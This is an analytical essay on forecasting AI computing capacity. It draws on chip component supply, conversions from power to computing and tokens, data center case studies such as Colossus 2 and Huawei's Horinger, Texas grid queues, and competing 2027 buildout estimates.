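Because an AI chip needs all three components, the scarcest one limits production. Packaging was the limit in late 2024 and early 2025, when the four designers used 98–99% of TSMC's capacity. Their share fell to around 85% as TSMC expanded. Memory then became scarce, and Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) reports that all three HBM suppliers were effectively sold out. The IEA expects the HBM shortage to last until at least the end of 2027.

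Packaging capacity seems to have tightened again. TrendForce's *AI Ignites Chip Arms Race for Advanced Capacity* (2026) describes chronic shortages, with orders spilling over from TSMC to SPIL, Amkor and Intel. This makes estimates based only on TSMC's packaging less reliable, since a count of its wafers would miss chips that other companies package. TrendForce also reports a tight supply of 3 nm wafers, which Epoch AI expects to get worse as Nvidia's next generation moves to that process. A forecaster who still relied on the best bottleneck measure from early 2025 would therefore miss part of the shortage.

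The memory figures need particular care because Epoch AI measures HBM in dollars, and a shortage can raise prices without adding any memory. The four designers' share also rose partly because US export controls cut off Chinese buyers. Samsung alone shipped an estimated 7 million HBM stacks to China in December 2024. When those purchases stopped, the American companies' share would have risen even if they bought no more than before.

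Spending has also shifted toward memory, which Epoch AI estimates grew from 52% of component costs for AI chips in early 2024 to 63% in late 2025. Total component spending rose from $22 billion in 2024 to $52 billion in 2025, but anyone using it to measure computing would have to separate the effect of higher prices from that of more memory per chip.

### How early factories give a signal

TSMC finishes a logic wafer about 10 weeks before the designer sells the chip, and packaging starts about eight weeks before the sale. Chips may then take another one or two quarters to go into service, so wafer output gives five to eight months' notice of operating capacity. The first signs of construction at a data center appear earlier. At Abilene, builders cleared land 16 months before the first building was running.

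The factories take much longer. TSMC announced its first Arizona factory in May 2020 and started volume production there at the end of 2024. SK hynix plans to spend 21.6 trillion won, about $15 billion, on production lines in Yongin by 2030, according to TelecomLead's *SK Hynix to Invest $15 bn in Yongin Semiconductor Cluster*. Packaging can expand faster, and TSMC nearly doubled its packaging capacity in 2025. Because memory and logic factories take years to build, plans for them are an earlier signal than data center construction. These plans help set an upper limit on AI computing several years ahead, but don't show how much of the output AI companies will buy.

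Factories can also open later than planned. In 2021, Samsung announced a factory in Taylor, Texas, that would open in 2024, then postponed it to 2026 while it looked for customers. Intel planned to start production in Ohio in 2025, but in February 2025 it moved the date to 2030 or 2031. A forecast of AI chip supply based on the original dates would have counted both factories years too early, and neither company had committed its whole factory to AI chips.

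Water use can reveal that a factory is about to open. In 2025, TSMC's new factories used 20% of the company's tap water while still testing their processes before mass production. This figure would be a useful early sign if outsiders could see it at the time, but TSMC scheduled the report containing it for August 2026, when some of those factories could already have been in production.

### Factory measures and the five tests

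HBM and packaging volumes track AI production much more closely than a factory's electricity or water use does, because AI chips use most of the HBM and packaging supply. These volumes still measure inputs, and the unsold H200s show that a chip can be finished without being used by a customer.

Wafer and packaging counts give a fairly regular lead of several months. Factory construction gives a lead of several years, but the delays are large and unpredictable. A forecaster can use planned factories to set a range for chip output at the end of the decade, then narrow it as factories produce wafers.

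The main advantage of chip factory data over satellite tracking is broader coverage. TSMC's quarterly accounts cover most of the world's advanced logic chips, while Epoch AI's data center database covers about 46% of AI computing. But the component estimates leave out Huawei and other Chinese designers. They also can't show which country the chips go to, or which AI company will use them.

Conversions from wafers to power and computing are less stable. A packaging wafer can support 27 to 51 kW of data center capacity, and newer chips do more computing per watt. The energy used to make a wafer also changes as a process matures. TSMC made 50% more 3 nm output per kWh in the second year of production than in the first. The wafer counts seem reasonably accurate. Epoch AI's quarterly estimates for 3 nm in 2025 were 4–13% higher than those of the research firm SemiAnalysis, possibly because Epoch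 AI assumed a fixed price.

Chipmakers can exaggerate planned capacity more easily than wafer revenue, which appears in their accounts. During a shortage, customers also have a reason to reserve capacity early and order more than they need, so a full order book may partly reflect fear of running short. Comparing orders with chips in storage and chips in use would help detect over-ordering, but companies rarely disclose all three.

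## Converting electricity into computing power and AI output

A gigawatt of data centers that opened in 2026 can do far more AI work than a gigawatt that opened in 2023. Anyone who tracks AI through its power capacity therefore has to convert power into work, which means multiplying four factors:

AI output = power × computing per watt × utilization × output per unit of computing

| Factor | How analysts estimate it | Recent change |
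|---|---|---|
| Power | Cooling equipment, permits, chip sales | Roughly doubles each year |
| Computing per watt | Chip specifications | Rises 1.3- to 1.5-fold a year |
| Utilization | Average power draw divided by capacity | Around 60–80%, trend unknown |
| Output per unit of computing | Tests of models on real chips, prices | Rises several-fold a year for a fixed task |

Analysts often count a language model's output in tokens, the word fragments that the model reads and writes. Suppose a data center has 1 GW of facility power and is filled with Nvidia B200 chips.

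1. Dividing by 2.44, Epoch AI's combined factor for a recent Nvidia system, leaves 410 MW for the chips themselves.
2. A B200 does as much 8-bit computing as 2.53 H100s and draws up to 1,200 watts, which gives 2.1 H100e per kilowatt. The site therefore has about 860,000 H100e.
3. At 70% utilization, it uses an average of about 600,000 H100e.
4. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates that a rack of 72 such chips can write about 400,000 tokens a second when it runs Kimi K2.6, a large Chinese model, on requests of 8,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens. That is 2,200 tokens a second for each H100e, or 1.3 billion for the whole site.

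The first two steps are fairly reliable if the chips are known, but the last depends heavily on what people ask for. By the same estimates, requests with 128,000 input tokens would cut the output of the same building and chips about 40-fold, to some 33 million tokens a second.

Utilization is hard to observe from outside, but it has limited room to grow. A site that went from 70% to 100% utilization would get 43% more computing from its chips, after which utilization could rise no further. Power draw is an imperfect guide to utilization because a chip uses electricity even while it waits for data. Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that the hourly rental price of an AI chip had risen by about 30% that year, which suggests that few usable chips were idle.

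### Computing per watt at the record sites

According to Epoch AI, the record IT power for a single AI data center has doubled every 10 months since mid-2024, or grown 2.3-fold a year, while the record computing capacity has doubled every seven months, or grown 3.3-fold a year. Dividing 3.3 by 2.3 suggests that computing capacity per watt rose about 1.4-fold a year.

The two series don't follow the same sites, though. Google's Papillion campus in Nebraska held the power record in August 2024, and xAI's Colossus 1 took the computing record a month later with much less power. The computing series also ends in May 2026, just before Colossus 2 raised the computing record from 760,000 to 1.1 million H100e, but the power series includes Colossus 2.

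| Site | Date | IT power (MW) | Computing (H100e) | H100e per MW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Papillion | August 2024 | 237 | 80,000 | 340 |
| Colossus 1 | September 2024 | 139 | 100,000 | 720 |
| New Carlisle | March 2026 | 910 | 690,000 | 760 |
| Colossus 2 | Mid-2026 | 946 | 1,112,000 | 1,175 |

Much of the variation in computing per watt between data centers comes from who built them rather than when they were built. Computing per watt appears to have more than tripled in under two years if we compare Papillion with Colossus 2, but hardly changed if we compare Colossus 1 with New Carlisle. Amazon fills New Carlisle with its own Trainium chips, which do less 8-bit computing per watt than Nvidia's latest.

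A more serious problem is that the 1.4 figure is partly an assumption. For most sites, Epoch AI derives computing power from its estimate of electrical power and the likely type of chip, so dividing computing power by electrical power largely recovers the chip's specifications. The two Colossus sites are better evidence because xAI disclosed the types and numbers of chips. Computing power per megawatt was 63% higher at the second site than at the first, which is growth of about 1.3-fold a year.

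Epoch AI tested how much errors in its data could affect the computing trend by running 1,000 simulations that randomly changed each site's size and opening date. Computing mostly grew between 2.3- and 5.1-fold a year in these simulations. If power grew exactly 2.3-fold a year, the annual growth in computing per watt could range from zero to more than a doubling. This range probably overstates the uncertainty, because an error in a site's power usually carries over into its computing and cancels out when computing is divided by power.

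*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) avoids the problem of mismatched sites by fitting every trend to the same 57 systems, all of which ranked among the world's ten most powerful when they opened between 2019 and early 2025. Performance grew 2.5-fold a year, power needs about 2.0-fold, and performance per watt 1.34-fold. The paper measures performance at 16 bits, whereas the record sites are compared at 8 bits, but the two approaches give similar answers.

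Broader totals also suggest that computing per watt is rising. The world's stock of AI computing tripled in 2025 while its power requirements roughly doubled, which implies a 1.5-fold gain. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of about 100,000 H100 chips at the end of 2023, 400,000 a year later and 1.7 million at the end of 2025. Based on the power capacity OpenAI disclosed, its computing per gigawatt rose about 1.3-fold in both 2024 and 2025. All these estimates rely on manufacturers' specifications, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears.

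### Why the chip and the number format matter

The next table uses the ratings in Epoch AI's chip sales data. It leaves out servers and cooling, which increase the electricity needed per chip by a factor that can vary.

| Chip | H100e per chip | Rated power (watts) | H100e per kW of chip power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | 0.32 | 400 | 0.8 |
| Nvidia H100 | 1.00 | 700 | 1.4 |
| Nvidia B200 | 2.53 | 1,200 | 2.1 |
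| Nvidia B300 | 2.53 | 1,400 | 1.8 |
| Google TPUv7 | 2.33 | 960 | 2.4 |
| Amazon Trainium2 | 0.67 | 500 | 1.3 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 0.77 | 700 | 1.1 |

By this measure, Nvidia's B300 is worse than the B200, because it uses more power to do the same amount of 8-bit computing. But Nvidia designed the B300 to do more 4-bit computing, which a count of H100-equivalents at 8 bits leaves out. Epoch AI lists 720 thousand trillion 4-bit operations per second for a rack of the earlier generation and 1,080 thousand trillion for a rack of the later one, a gain of 50%. A company whose models run well at 4 bits gets the full benefit of that gain.

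AI developers have moved much of their training from 32-bit numbers to 16-bit, and some of it to 8-bit. Each step lets a chip do more operations with the same electricity, as long as the model still works with less precise numbers. An analyst therefore has to keep the number format fixed to measure hardware progress, but doing so can understate how much work the hardware does.

### Horinger and Colossus 2

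Power can be a misleading measure for comparing countries' computing capacity, as Huawei's Horinger campus in Inner Mongolia shows. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates that the four buildings with dense cooling equipment have 286 MW of IT power, 30% as much as Colossus 2. Yet the campus has only about 81,000 H100 equivalents of computing capacity, or 7% as much as Colossus 2.

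Part of the gap arises because the 286 MW covers all four buildings, while the 81,000 H100e covers only the three that are running. Cottier and Bye expect the fourth to start by December 2026. If the buildings have about equal power, the three running ones have 215 MW and about 380 H100e per megawatt, a third of the figure for Colossus 2. The 90% range for computing is 36,000 to 141,000 H100e, and even the top of that range would give only 56% as much computing per megawatt as Colossus 2.

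The chips explain a good deal of this. US export controls restrict Huawei's access to the best manufacturing, and its Ascend 910C does roughly 50–60% as much 8-bit computing per watt as Nvidia's B200 and B300. The rest comes from the estimated IT power beyond the chips' own rating. Cottier and Bye estimate that the three buildings hold about 113,000 chips, or 1.9 kW of IT power per chip, which is 2.7 times the 910C's rating. The multiple is 1.74 for the Nvidia system that Epoch AI uses as its standard. Huawei's servers may need that much more power, or the campus may have more cooling than its computers require, as Google's Omaha site seems to.

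Cottier and Bye derived their chip count from the power estimate, so it can't settle the question. The count is at least plausible, since it would be about 11% of the 910C chips that Huawei had sold by the end of March 2026.

The same mismatch appears in national figures. China accounts for about a quarter of the world's data center electricity use, according to the IEA. But Epoch AI's *AI chips* puts China's share of the AI computing sold since 2022 at about 10%, including chips made in China, and the US share at 72%. The two shares aren't directly comparable because the electricity figure covers all data centers, not just those used for AI, but ranking countries by data center power would still overstate China's AI computing.

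### Installed computing and new computing

Published growth rates for the world's AI computing capacity range from 2.5-fold to 3.3-fold a year. Epoch AI published the higher rate, with a 90% range of 2.7 to 4.1, and describes it as growth in total capacity. However, the trend is fitted to the computing power of chips sold each quarter from 2022 to 2025, so it measures growth in the capacity added each quarter. A later Epoch AI estimate, which also measures additions but starts in 2024, is 2.5-fold a year, or a doubling every nine months. Only the earlier estimate includes 2023, when additions grew about sixfold after ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out.

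In 2025, the stock tripled while additions to it grew 2.7-fold. These two rates and the 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025 are enough to calculate the earlier totals. The last row assumes that additions grow 2.5-fold in 2026.

| Year | Added (million H100e) | Total sold by year-end (million H100e) | Growth of additions | Growth of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 4.9 | 6.7 | | 3.8-fold |
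| 2025 | 13.3 | 20 | 2.7-fold | 3.0-fold |
| 2026 (assumed) | 33 | 53 | 2.5-fold | 2.7-fold |

The total has been growing faster than additions because growth in additions has been slowing from a very high rate. After the 2023 surge, companies were buying several times as much computing each year as they already had. If additions kept growing 2.5-fold, the total's growth would gradually settle at that rate too. Epoch AI's November 2026 update fits this pattern, with a headline estimate that computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year.

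The distinction matters most in a downturn. If companies bought another 13.3 million H100e in 2026, the world's stock of AI computing would still rise by two-thirds, even though additions would have stopped growing and chipmakers' investors might conclude that the boom was over. If companies kept spending constant instead, the stock would rise by nearly 90%, because chips have been getting about 30% more cost-effective each year.

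### From computing to tokens

A language model's speed depends on how fast the chips can read from memory, as well as how many operations they can perform per second. The model first processes the whole input in parallel, which keeps the chips' calculating circuits busy. It then writes the answer one token at a time, and for every token the chips have to read the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, from memory. For Kimi K2.6 stored at 4 bits per weight, a rack takes roughly 0.9 milliseconds to read the weights, which total about 500 gigabytes.

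Reading all those weights to write one token for one person would leave the calculating circuits mostly idle, so operators serve many people at once, and each reading yields a token for every user. In Epoch AI's model, output per rack rises until there are about 870 simultaneous users, when calculation becomes the limit. With inputs of 25,000 tokens instead of 8,000, that happens at about 130 users.

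Operators can also use better software to get more output from the same chips. In speculative decoding, a small model guesses the next few tokens and the large model checks them all in one pass. Epoch AI estimates that this raises total output by 1.6 to 2 times. Another technique uses circuits that are idle while the model writes to start processing the next group's inputs. Both could raise output without new power capacity or any change visible in a satellite image.

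Epoch AI compared its model with 111 test runs of Kimi K2.5 on Nvidia chips to see how close real systems come to the theoretical maximum. The chips reached about 65% of their peak calculating speed and 30% of their peak memory speed. Accounting for this lowered the estimated output of a rack from 640,000 tokens a second to 400,000. These percentages describe how well the chips perform while running, so they belong in the last factor of the formula, not in utilization.

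Epoch AI applied its estimates to all 3.4 million of the latest Nvidia chips sold by the end of 2025. These chips could generate 20 billion tokens a second with 8,000-token inputs, 6 billion with 25,000-token inputs and 500 million with 128,000-token inputs. At full load, they would need about 11 GW of facility power. A 1,000-token answer would therefore use about 0.15 watt-hours with the shortest inputs and about 6 with the longest.

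Agents working on long tasks often need long inputs because they have to keep track of documents, code and their own earlier steps. This work depends more on memory speed, which has been growing faster than calculating speed. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity for agentic inference grew 4.6-fold in a year, compared with 2.6-fold for 8-bit computing. Hardware changes alone therefore made each H100e about 1.8 times as productive for this kind of work.

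### What a flat gigawatt count could hide

The IEA estimates that the energy used per AI task has fallen at least tenfold a year. If companies kept up that rate of improvement without adding data center capacity, the same electricity would run at least ten times as many identical tasks after one year and at least a hundred times as many after two.

Prices give a second estimate, since a provider that needs less computing for a task can charge less. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026), Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given score on a benchmark, a standard test of AI models, has been falling about 13-fold a year. For some scores the drop has been much faster: the cost of scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science fell 750-fold in less than 18 months, from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents.

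*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found a slower decline in the price of a given level of performance, 5- to 10-fold a year for leading models on tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and software engineering. An earlier Epoch AI summary put the annual decline at 9- to 900-fold, depending on the score. This range is so wide that the choice of test affects the calculation more than anything else.

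| Assumption, with power held constant | Output after one year | Output after two years |
|---|---|---|
| Only computing per watt improves, 1.4-fold a year | 1.4 | 2 |
| Cost of a benchmark score falls 5-fold a year | 5 | 25 |
| Energy per task falls 10-fold a year | 10 | 100 |
| Cost of a benchmark score falls 13-fold a year | 13 | 170 |

The rows are alternatives, so multiplying them would count the same improvements twice. For example, energy per task already includes gains in computing per watt. The rows based on prices also assume that price falls in line with energy use, but cheaper hardware accounts for some of the decline, and providers can also cut their profit margins. If chips become 30% more cost-effective each year, Gundlach and colleagues' figures leave a 4- to 8-fold annual gain from software and thinner margins.

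The first row overstates the gain at an existing site, because operators don't replace all their chips every year. If a site used a fifth of its power for new chips that were 1.4 times as efficient as the old ones, its total computing would rise by only 8%. Software improvements can spread much faster, since a provider can run a more efficient model on chips it already has.

The larger problem is that the tasks people request change. The IEA calculates that answering every conventional internet search with a simple AI text query would take less than 4 TWh a year, under 1% of what data centers use. But newer uses can need a thousand times as much energy as a text query. If one request in a hundred changed from a text query to one of these, the average energy per request would rise 11-fold and cancel a year's improvement in efficiency. If the number of requests stayed the same, electricity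 use would too, even though some requests were for far more ambitious tasks.

Token counts suggest that measuring AI use by power alone would miss most of its growth. Epoch AI reports that the number of tokens Google processes, and an outside estimate for all providers, have both been growing about tenfold a year. AI's power requirements have been doubling each year and its computing tripling. Tokens per unit of installed computing must therefore have grown about threefold a year, and tokens per gigawatt about fivefold. Some of that growth may come from companies using a larger share of their chips to serve customers, or from sending easy requests to small models. Most of the tokens are also input, which takes less computing to process than output.

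### Two earlier mistakes about computing and electricity

In 1999, Peter Huber and Mark Mills argued in *Forbes* that the internet was already a large consumer of US electricity, and that half the grid could be powering the digital economy within a decade. Jonathan Koomey and colleagues at the Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory replied that Huber and Mills had overestimated the internet's electricity use about eightfold, largely by assuming that equipment drew much more power than it did. The forecast proved far too high, and a quarter century later all US data centers together use about 5% of the country's electricity.

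Huber and Mills started with a bad estimate of power per device and extrapolated from the growth in devices. Mytton criticizes more recent forecasts for taking a similar shortcut and multiplying the energy one AI query uses by the growth in users. That approach assumes that hardware efficiency and the amount of computing per query stay constant, although they are the two fastest-changing parts of the conversion.

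Tracking data centers' electricity use would have missed most of the growth in computing in the 2010s. Masanet and colleagues estimated in *Science* in 2020 that the computing done by the world's data centers rose by about 550% from 2010 to 2018, while their energy use rose by about 6%.

Computing grew by about 26% a year and computing per unit of energy by about 25%, so energy use barely rose. Efficiency improved because companies moved their work from small, underused server rooms into large cloud data centers, ran several virtual machines on each server, and used less energy for cooling. The servers also improved.

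### Whether the efficiency gains are used up

Mytton argues that the biggest source of those gains is gone. Cloud companies could once save a lot of energy by taking over work from inefficient company server rooms, but AI developers use large, modern data centers from the start. Better cooling would add little, since eliminating all the overhead at Google's data centers would save only about 8% of their electricity.

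That is a good argument about buildings, but it doesn't show that computing as a whole has run out of efficiency gains. AI hardware has been improving by 30–50% a year in computing per watt, faster than the 25% a year that all the gains of the 2010s achieved together. The two figures measure different kinds of computing, but they show no sign of a slowdown. Software has been improving faster still. Epoch AI estimates that each year, training a model to the same level of capability takes about a sixth as much computing as the year before. Mytton also expects further gains from better chips, model designs and scheduling, and from using smaller models for more of the work.

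The main change since the 2010s is how fast computing grows. AI computing has been roughly tripling each year, far faster than hardware efficiency could plausibly improve. If it were growing by 26% a year and its efficiency by 40%, AI's electricity use would fall by about 10% a year. Efficiency may even add to the growth in computing, since cheaper AI can lead people to use much more of it, as Mytton notes.

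Some of the current gains will run out too. Developers can't keep halving the number of bits per number for long once they reach 4. Serving software that already reaches 65% of a chip's peak calculating speed can improve by a factor of at most about 1.5, and memory use at 30% can rise by a factor of a little over three. Better model designs have no obvious limit, but they are the part of the conversion that outsiders can observe least.

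## Forecasting from construction sites and grid requests

BloombergNEF's *Six Things to Know About BNEF’s New US Data Center Capacity Outlook* (2026) forecasts that US data centers will have 118 GW of capacity in 2030. They had about 47 GW at the end of 2025, according to Utility Dive (2026), so the forecast depends on about 71 GW more opening in five years. The projects that could supply it range from ones announced only in a press release to finished buildings waiting for chillers, and a forecaster has to judge which will open and when.

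### From announcement to full load

According to BloombergNEF, Microsoft, Meta, Alphabet and Amazon take about 3 years to start construction on a project and another 2.3 years to build it. Other developers take 5.7 years to start and 2.7 years to build. The big four are therefore nearly three years faster before construction starts, but only about five months faster during it.

The fastest AI sites take much less time. Abilene's first building took 16 months, and Colossus took 122 days, partly because xAI converted an existing warehouse. Epoch AI assumes 150 days between a finished roof and first operation, to allow time to fit out the interior, install racks and connect the network. It assumes a longer gap if the site still lacks cooling or power equipment. Operation can start soon after the chillers are in place. It started about three months later at Abilene's first building and about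 a month later at a Nebius site in New Jersey.

A data center project can take more than four years from land purchase to delivery, and a grid connection takes 7 to 10 years in several metropolitan areas, according to *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled* (Knuhtsen, Barkin and Ontiveros, 2026). The three are analysts at SemiAnalysis, a research firm that sells data center forecasts.

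| Stage | Usual time until first operation | What is known about completion |
|---|---|---|
| Announcement | No usual time | Low; many projects have no land, power or customer |
| Land purchase | Often more than 4 years | Big developers buy more sites than they use |
| Grid request | Up to 7–10 years in crowded areas | 41% of requested capacity in Texas qualified for the first joint study |
| Permits | 2–3 years if work starts at once | Better, but a permit doesn't oblige anyone to build |
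| Land clearing | 16 months at Abilene, 2.3–2.7 years on average | Probably high for the first buildings, lower for later ones |
| Roof | About 5 months | Probably very high, though often late |
| Cooling equipment | 1–3 months | Probably the highest |
| Power-on | | Full load can take years; Texas sites had used 43% of their approved capacity |

Build times are much better documented than completion rates, so the entries without a number in the last column are judgments. Knuhtsen and colleagues instead use a rule of thumb that a project is past its riskiest phase once the developer has at least two of the following: secured land, a defined source of power, and approved permits. Orders for equipment with long lead times are also strong evidence that a project will go ahead, because they require deposits.

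The developer's experience matters too. BloombergNEF found that companies that had never built a data center announced 52 of the 100 largest US projects, and those 52 projects total 87 GW. Experienced developers are also attempting much bigger sites than before. Among the 100 largest projects, the median ratio of a project's size to its developer's previous largest rose from 2.1 in early 2015 to 8.7 in late 2025.

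### Why grid queues overstate demand

The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which runs the grid for most of the state, keeps a list of large users who want to connect. Their requests totaled 63 GW at the end of 2024 and 226 GW by November 2025, according to *ERCOT's large load queue has nearly quadrupled in a single year* (Latitude Media, 2025). Another 198 requests in the first three months of 2026 brought the total to about 410 GW, according to *Interconnection and Grid Analysis Update* (Billo, 2026), which was presented to ERCOT's board. *ERCOT Update* (Vegas, 2026), by ERCOT's chief executive, puts the total by June at 474 GW, about 90% of it for data centers. ERCOT's highest demand on record is 85.5 GW.

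ABC13's *As data centers seek to tap Texas’ energy* reports that a company used to get onto the list just by filling out an information form, and that speculators did so without the work needed to finance and build anything. Clean Power Press (2026) describes how a developer who doesn't know which part of the grid has room can also file for the same campus at several substations. The IEA's point about oversized connections applies even to projects that get built.

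These effects multiply. Suppose a developer wants one 500 MW campus, files truthful applications at three substations and, once the campus is running, draws 70% of its capacity. The queue lists 1,500 MW for a site that will use 350 MW, overstating its demand more than fourfold.

Forecasts that take grid requests at face value are unrealistic. Texas utilities' submissions added up to a peak demand of 368 GW in 2032, a figure ERCOT itself considers wrong.

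Texas has since made it harder for projects to stay in the queue for a grid connection. A 2025 state law, Senate Bill 6, requires developers to show control of a site, pay at least $100,000 for a study and accept cuts to their power supply in emergencies. Knuhtsen and colleagues say that speculative filings slowed afterward. In June 2026, regulators also approved Batch Zero, a study that assesses projects of 75 MW or more together and sets how much power each can draw in each year from 2028 to 2032, based on what the grid can carry.

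In late July, projects requesting 205 GW were eligible for Batch Zero. Another 274 GW had no qualifying earlier study, and 20 GW had one but had not submitted a required technical model. Vegas's categories add up to 498 GW, so 41% of the requested capacity was eligible.

Developers also have to post security of $50,000 per megawatt, or $50 million for a 1 GW campus. By Epoch AI's estimates, that is less than 0.2% of the cost of the buildings and chips, so a speculator with modest backing could still afford to hold a place. ERCOT also plans to check a sample of projects for equipment orders, land agreements, customer contracts and construction contracts, which is probably a better test.

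Outside analysts discount the queue more heavily. Knuhtsen and colleagues classed 311 of the 410 GW as "phantom" demand, leaving about 99 GW, or 24%. *ERCOT Large Load* (Haubert, 2026) reports that in June the energy data firm Enverus expected only 55 projects, totaling 21.7 GW, to get into Batch Zero and another 37 GW to wait for later rounds. ERCOT's count of eligible capacity was more than nine times the Enverus figure, although eligibility is only preliminary.

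On August 3, 2026, Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of the projects. ERCOT paused the Batch Zero study and stopped giving large data centers approval to switch on (ERCOT, 2026). Regulators later let it keep processing projects during the audit (Pillsbury, 2026), and it issued conditional classifications on September 3. The audit report is due around December 10 (Walton, 2026) and could provide the best official estimate yet of how much of the queue is real.

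ERCOT also publishes how much power large users have drawn, the most useful part of its data for tracking AI. In March 2026 it had approved 9.0 GW of large loads to operate and had observed 3.9 GW in use, according to lli-radar's *ERCOT · Large-load interconnection · the public record*. The observed figure is the sum of each site's record peak, even if the peaks came on different days, according to ERCOT's *Large Load Interconnection Status Update* (2026), so the load at any one moment was probably lower. The 3.9 GW is under 1% of the queue, but that isn't a completion rate, because most of the projects weren't due to open by then.

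PJM, the mid-Atlantic grid, had about 16 GW of data center capacity at the end of 2025, more than any other US region and well above the 8.9 GW in Texas. Developers there apply to local utilities, whose forecasts PJM reviews, so there is no regional total to compare with ERCOT's 474 GW. PJM's independent market monitor has asked federal regulators to let it create a queue for large loads and delay connections until there is enough supply, according to Particle.news' *New Forecast Sees AI Data Centers Using 106 GW by 2035*. Until PJM has such a queue, installed capacity is the safer basis for comparing the two regions. Knuhtsen and colleagues put the national queue at over 1,000 GW in June 2026, about double the level six months earlier.

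### Gas plants that bypass the queue

Some developers plan to build gas power plants on their own sites to avoid waiting for a grid connection. BloombergNEF counts 124 GW of announced on-site gas capacity for US data centers but can match only 56% of it to a target opening date. *How AI is powered* (2026), from the environmental group Better Data Center Project, counts 177 GW.

The IEA checked such projects using satellite images and found that around a fifth had started clearing land or building. The share eventually built could be higher or lower, since some of the others may start later and some of those under way may never finish. If the same share applied to capacity, about 25 GW of BloombergNEF's total would be under way. Reliable on-site supply needs 30–70% more generating capacity than the data centers use, so 25 GW could support 15 to 19 GW of data centers. The IEA expects data centers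 to have 15 to 27 GW of on-site gas power by 2030, mostly in the United States. It also doubts that building a gas plant is always faster than waiting for the grid, since orders for gas turbines rose by 70% in 2025 and manufacturers can't keep up.

BloombergNEF's long-term forecast depends on these plants. It expects 194 GW of US data centers in 2035, 147 GW more than in 2025, and estimates that the grid has never connected more than 10 GW of them in a year. Ten years at that pace would connect 100 GW, and on-site gas would have to supply most of the rest. BloombergNEF puts the requirement at 48 GW.

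### What holds projects up

In April 2026, news articles such as *Almost Half of US Data Centers That Were Supposed to Open* (Wilkins, 2026) reported that about half of the US data centers due that year faced delay or cancellation. The claim came from the research firm Sightline Climate, which expected 12 GW in 2026 and found only about 5 GW under construction. Knuhtsen and colleagues reply that the two largest cloud companies alone were building more than 5 GW, and that Sightline's list probably consists mostly of big public announcements, the projects most likely to be delayed. This criticism is fair, though it comes from a competitor whose own data are mostly behind a paywall.

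Data center projects can be delayed in different ways. In one example, the developer DataOne set out in March 2025 to deliver 100 MW to Nebius in New Jersey by the end of the year. The shell went up remarkably fast, but suppliers delivered late, and installing the electrical and cooling systems took far longer than building the shell. Only about 25 MW was running in mid-December. The first 50 MW took 10 or 11 months instead of the planned four, which is still very quick for the industry.

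The developers of Oracle's campus in Doña Ana County, New Mexico, planned two gas power plants, each just under the pollution limit that would have triggered a stricter permit, but state officials doubted that the plants would stay under it. In April 2026 Oracle switched to fuel cells, which pollute less but need the same new gas pipeline. New Mexico had already refused to let the pipeline cross state land, and in May the federal regulator opened a full review of the route. Oracle told investors in June that it would deliver the campus in the first half of 2027, but Knuhtsen and colleagues expect 2029.

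Local opposition slowed every step of that project, but they argue that it rarely stops a well-funded one. Developers more often withdraw before a vote and move to a county with less opposition. Formal bans had had little effect by April 2026. Legislators in at least 12 states had filed moratorium bills, and four Indiana counties had passed bans, but none of the four had any data centers. Maine's governor vetoed what would have been the first statewide ban, in a state where less than 5 MW of data center capacity was planned.

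The Texas pause came two months after that analysis and was much more serious, because it affected one of the country's biggest markets and could stop finished buildings from switching on. BloombergNEF warned that the audit could delay 49.8 GW (Patel, 2026, *Texas Audit Could Delay 49.8 GW of Data Center Load*). A count of moratoria is therefore a poor measure of their effect. An analyst has to look up how much capacity is under construction in each place.

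Equipment shortages affect the whole industry. Most critical electrical equipment takes more than a year to arrive, one part for large transformers takes three to five years, and several major manufacturers have sold out their main product lines for the next three to four years. When a project with equipment on order is cancelled, the manufacturer gives its production slot to the next buyer, so national capacity falls by less than the project's planned capacity. Cancelling a project that never ordered equipment doesn't change when other projects receive theirs.

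### The dispute over 2027

In the fall of 2026, the investor Brad Gerstner said on a podcast that SemiAnalysis's forecast of 43 GW of new data centers in 2027 was too aggressive, and guessed about 25 GW on a "hunch". Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Patel (2026) responded for SemiAnalysis in *Datacenters 2027* with a headline figure of 50 GW worldwide. They cite 40 campuses with more than 24 GW due in 2027, most of them over halfway built, with outdoor cooling and electrical equipment already in place. They also report a total of 60 GW under construction and just under $1 trillion of binding data center leases signed so far in 2026.

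The 40 campuses are strong evidence against Gerstner's number. They would nearly reach 25 GW by themselves, and SemiAnalysis says several hundred sites are at an advanced stage. Gerstner would be right only if a large part of the 24 GW slipped into 2028 or almost no other sites opened.

The case for 43 to 50 GW is weaker, because it depends on how quickly builders finish the rest of the 60 GW. If projects take 2.3 to 2.7 years to build, as BloombergNEF finds, and their start dates are spread evenly, 22 to 26 GW would open in a year. If they take 16 months, as Abilene's first building did, 45 GW would. So both sides' numbers are consistent with 60 GW under construction. SemiAnalysis says the biggest US cloud companies are starting more construction than ever. That would lower both one-year estimates, since more of the 60 GW would have started recently.

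Electricity could be another obstacle. BloombergNEF's forecast based on chip sales puts 64% of new capacity in the United States. At that share, adding 43 to 50 GW worldwide in 2027 would mean adding 27 to 32 GW in the United States, around three times the most the US grid has connected in a year. Chips may be scarce as well. TSMC's packaging capacity at the end of 2026 would supply enough chips for about 28 to 49 GW of data centers a year, and Ontiveros and colleagues acknowledge that memory and logic chips could become the main constraint. In April, TechInsights' *Made in China, Fueled by the Gulf* (2026) forecast a little over 100 GW of new capacity worldwide in five years, an average of only about 20 GW a year.

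More than 25 GW therefore looks likely, but 50 GW would require construction, power and chips all to go well.

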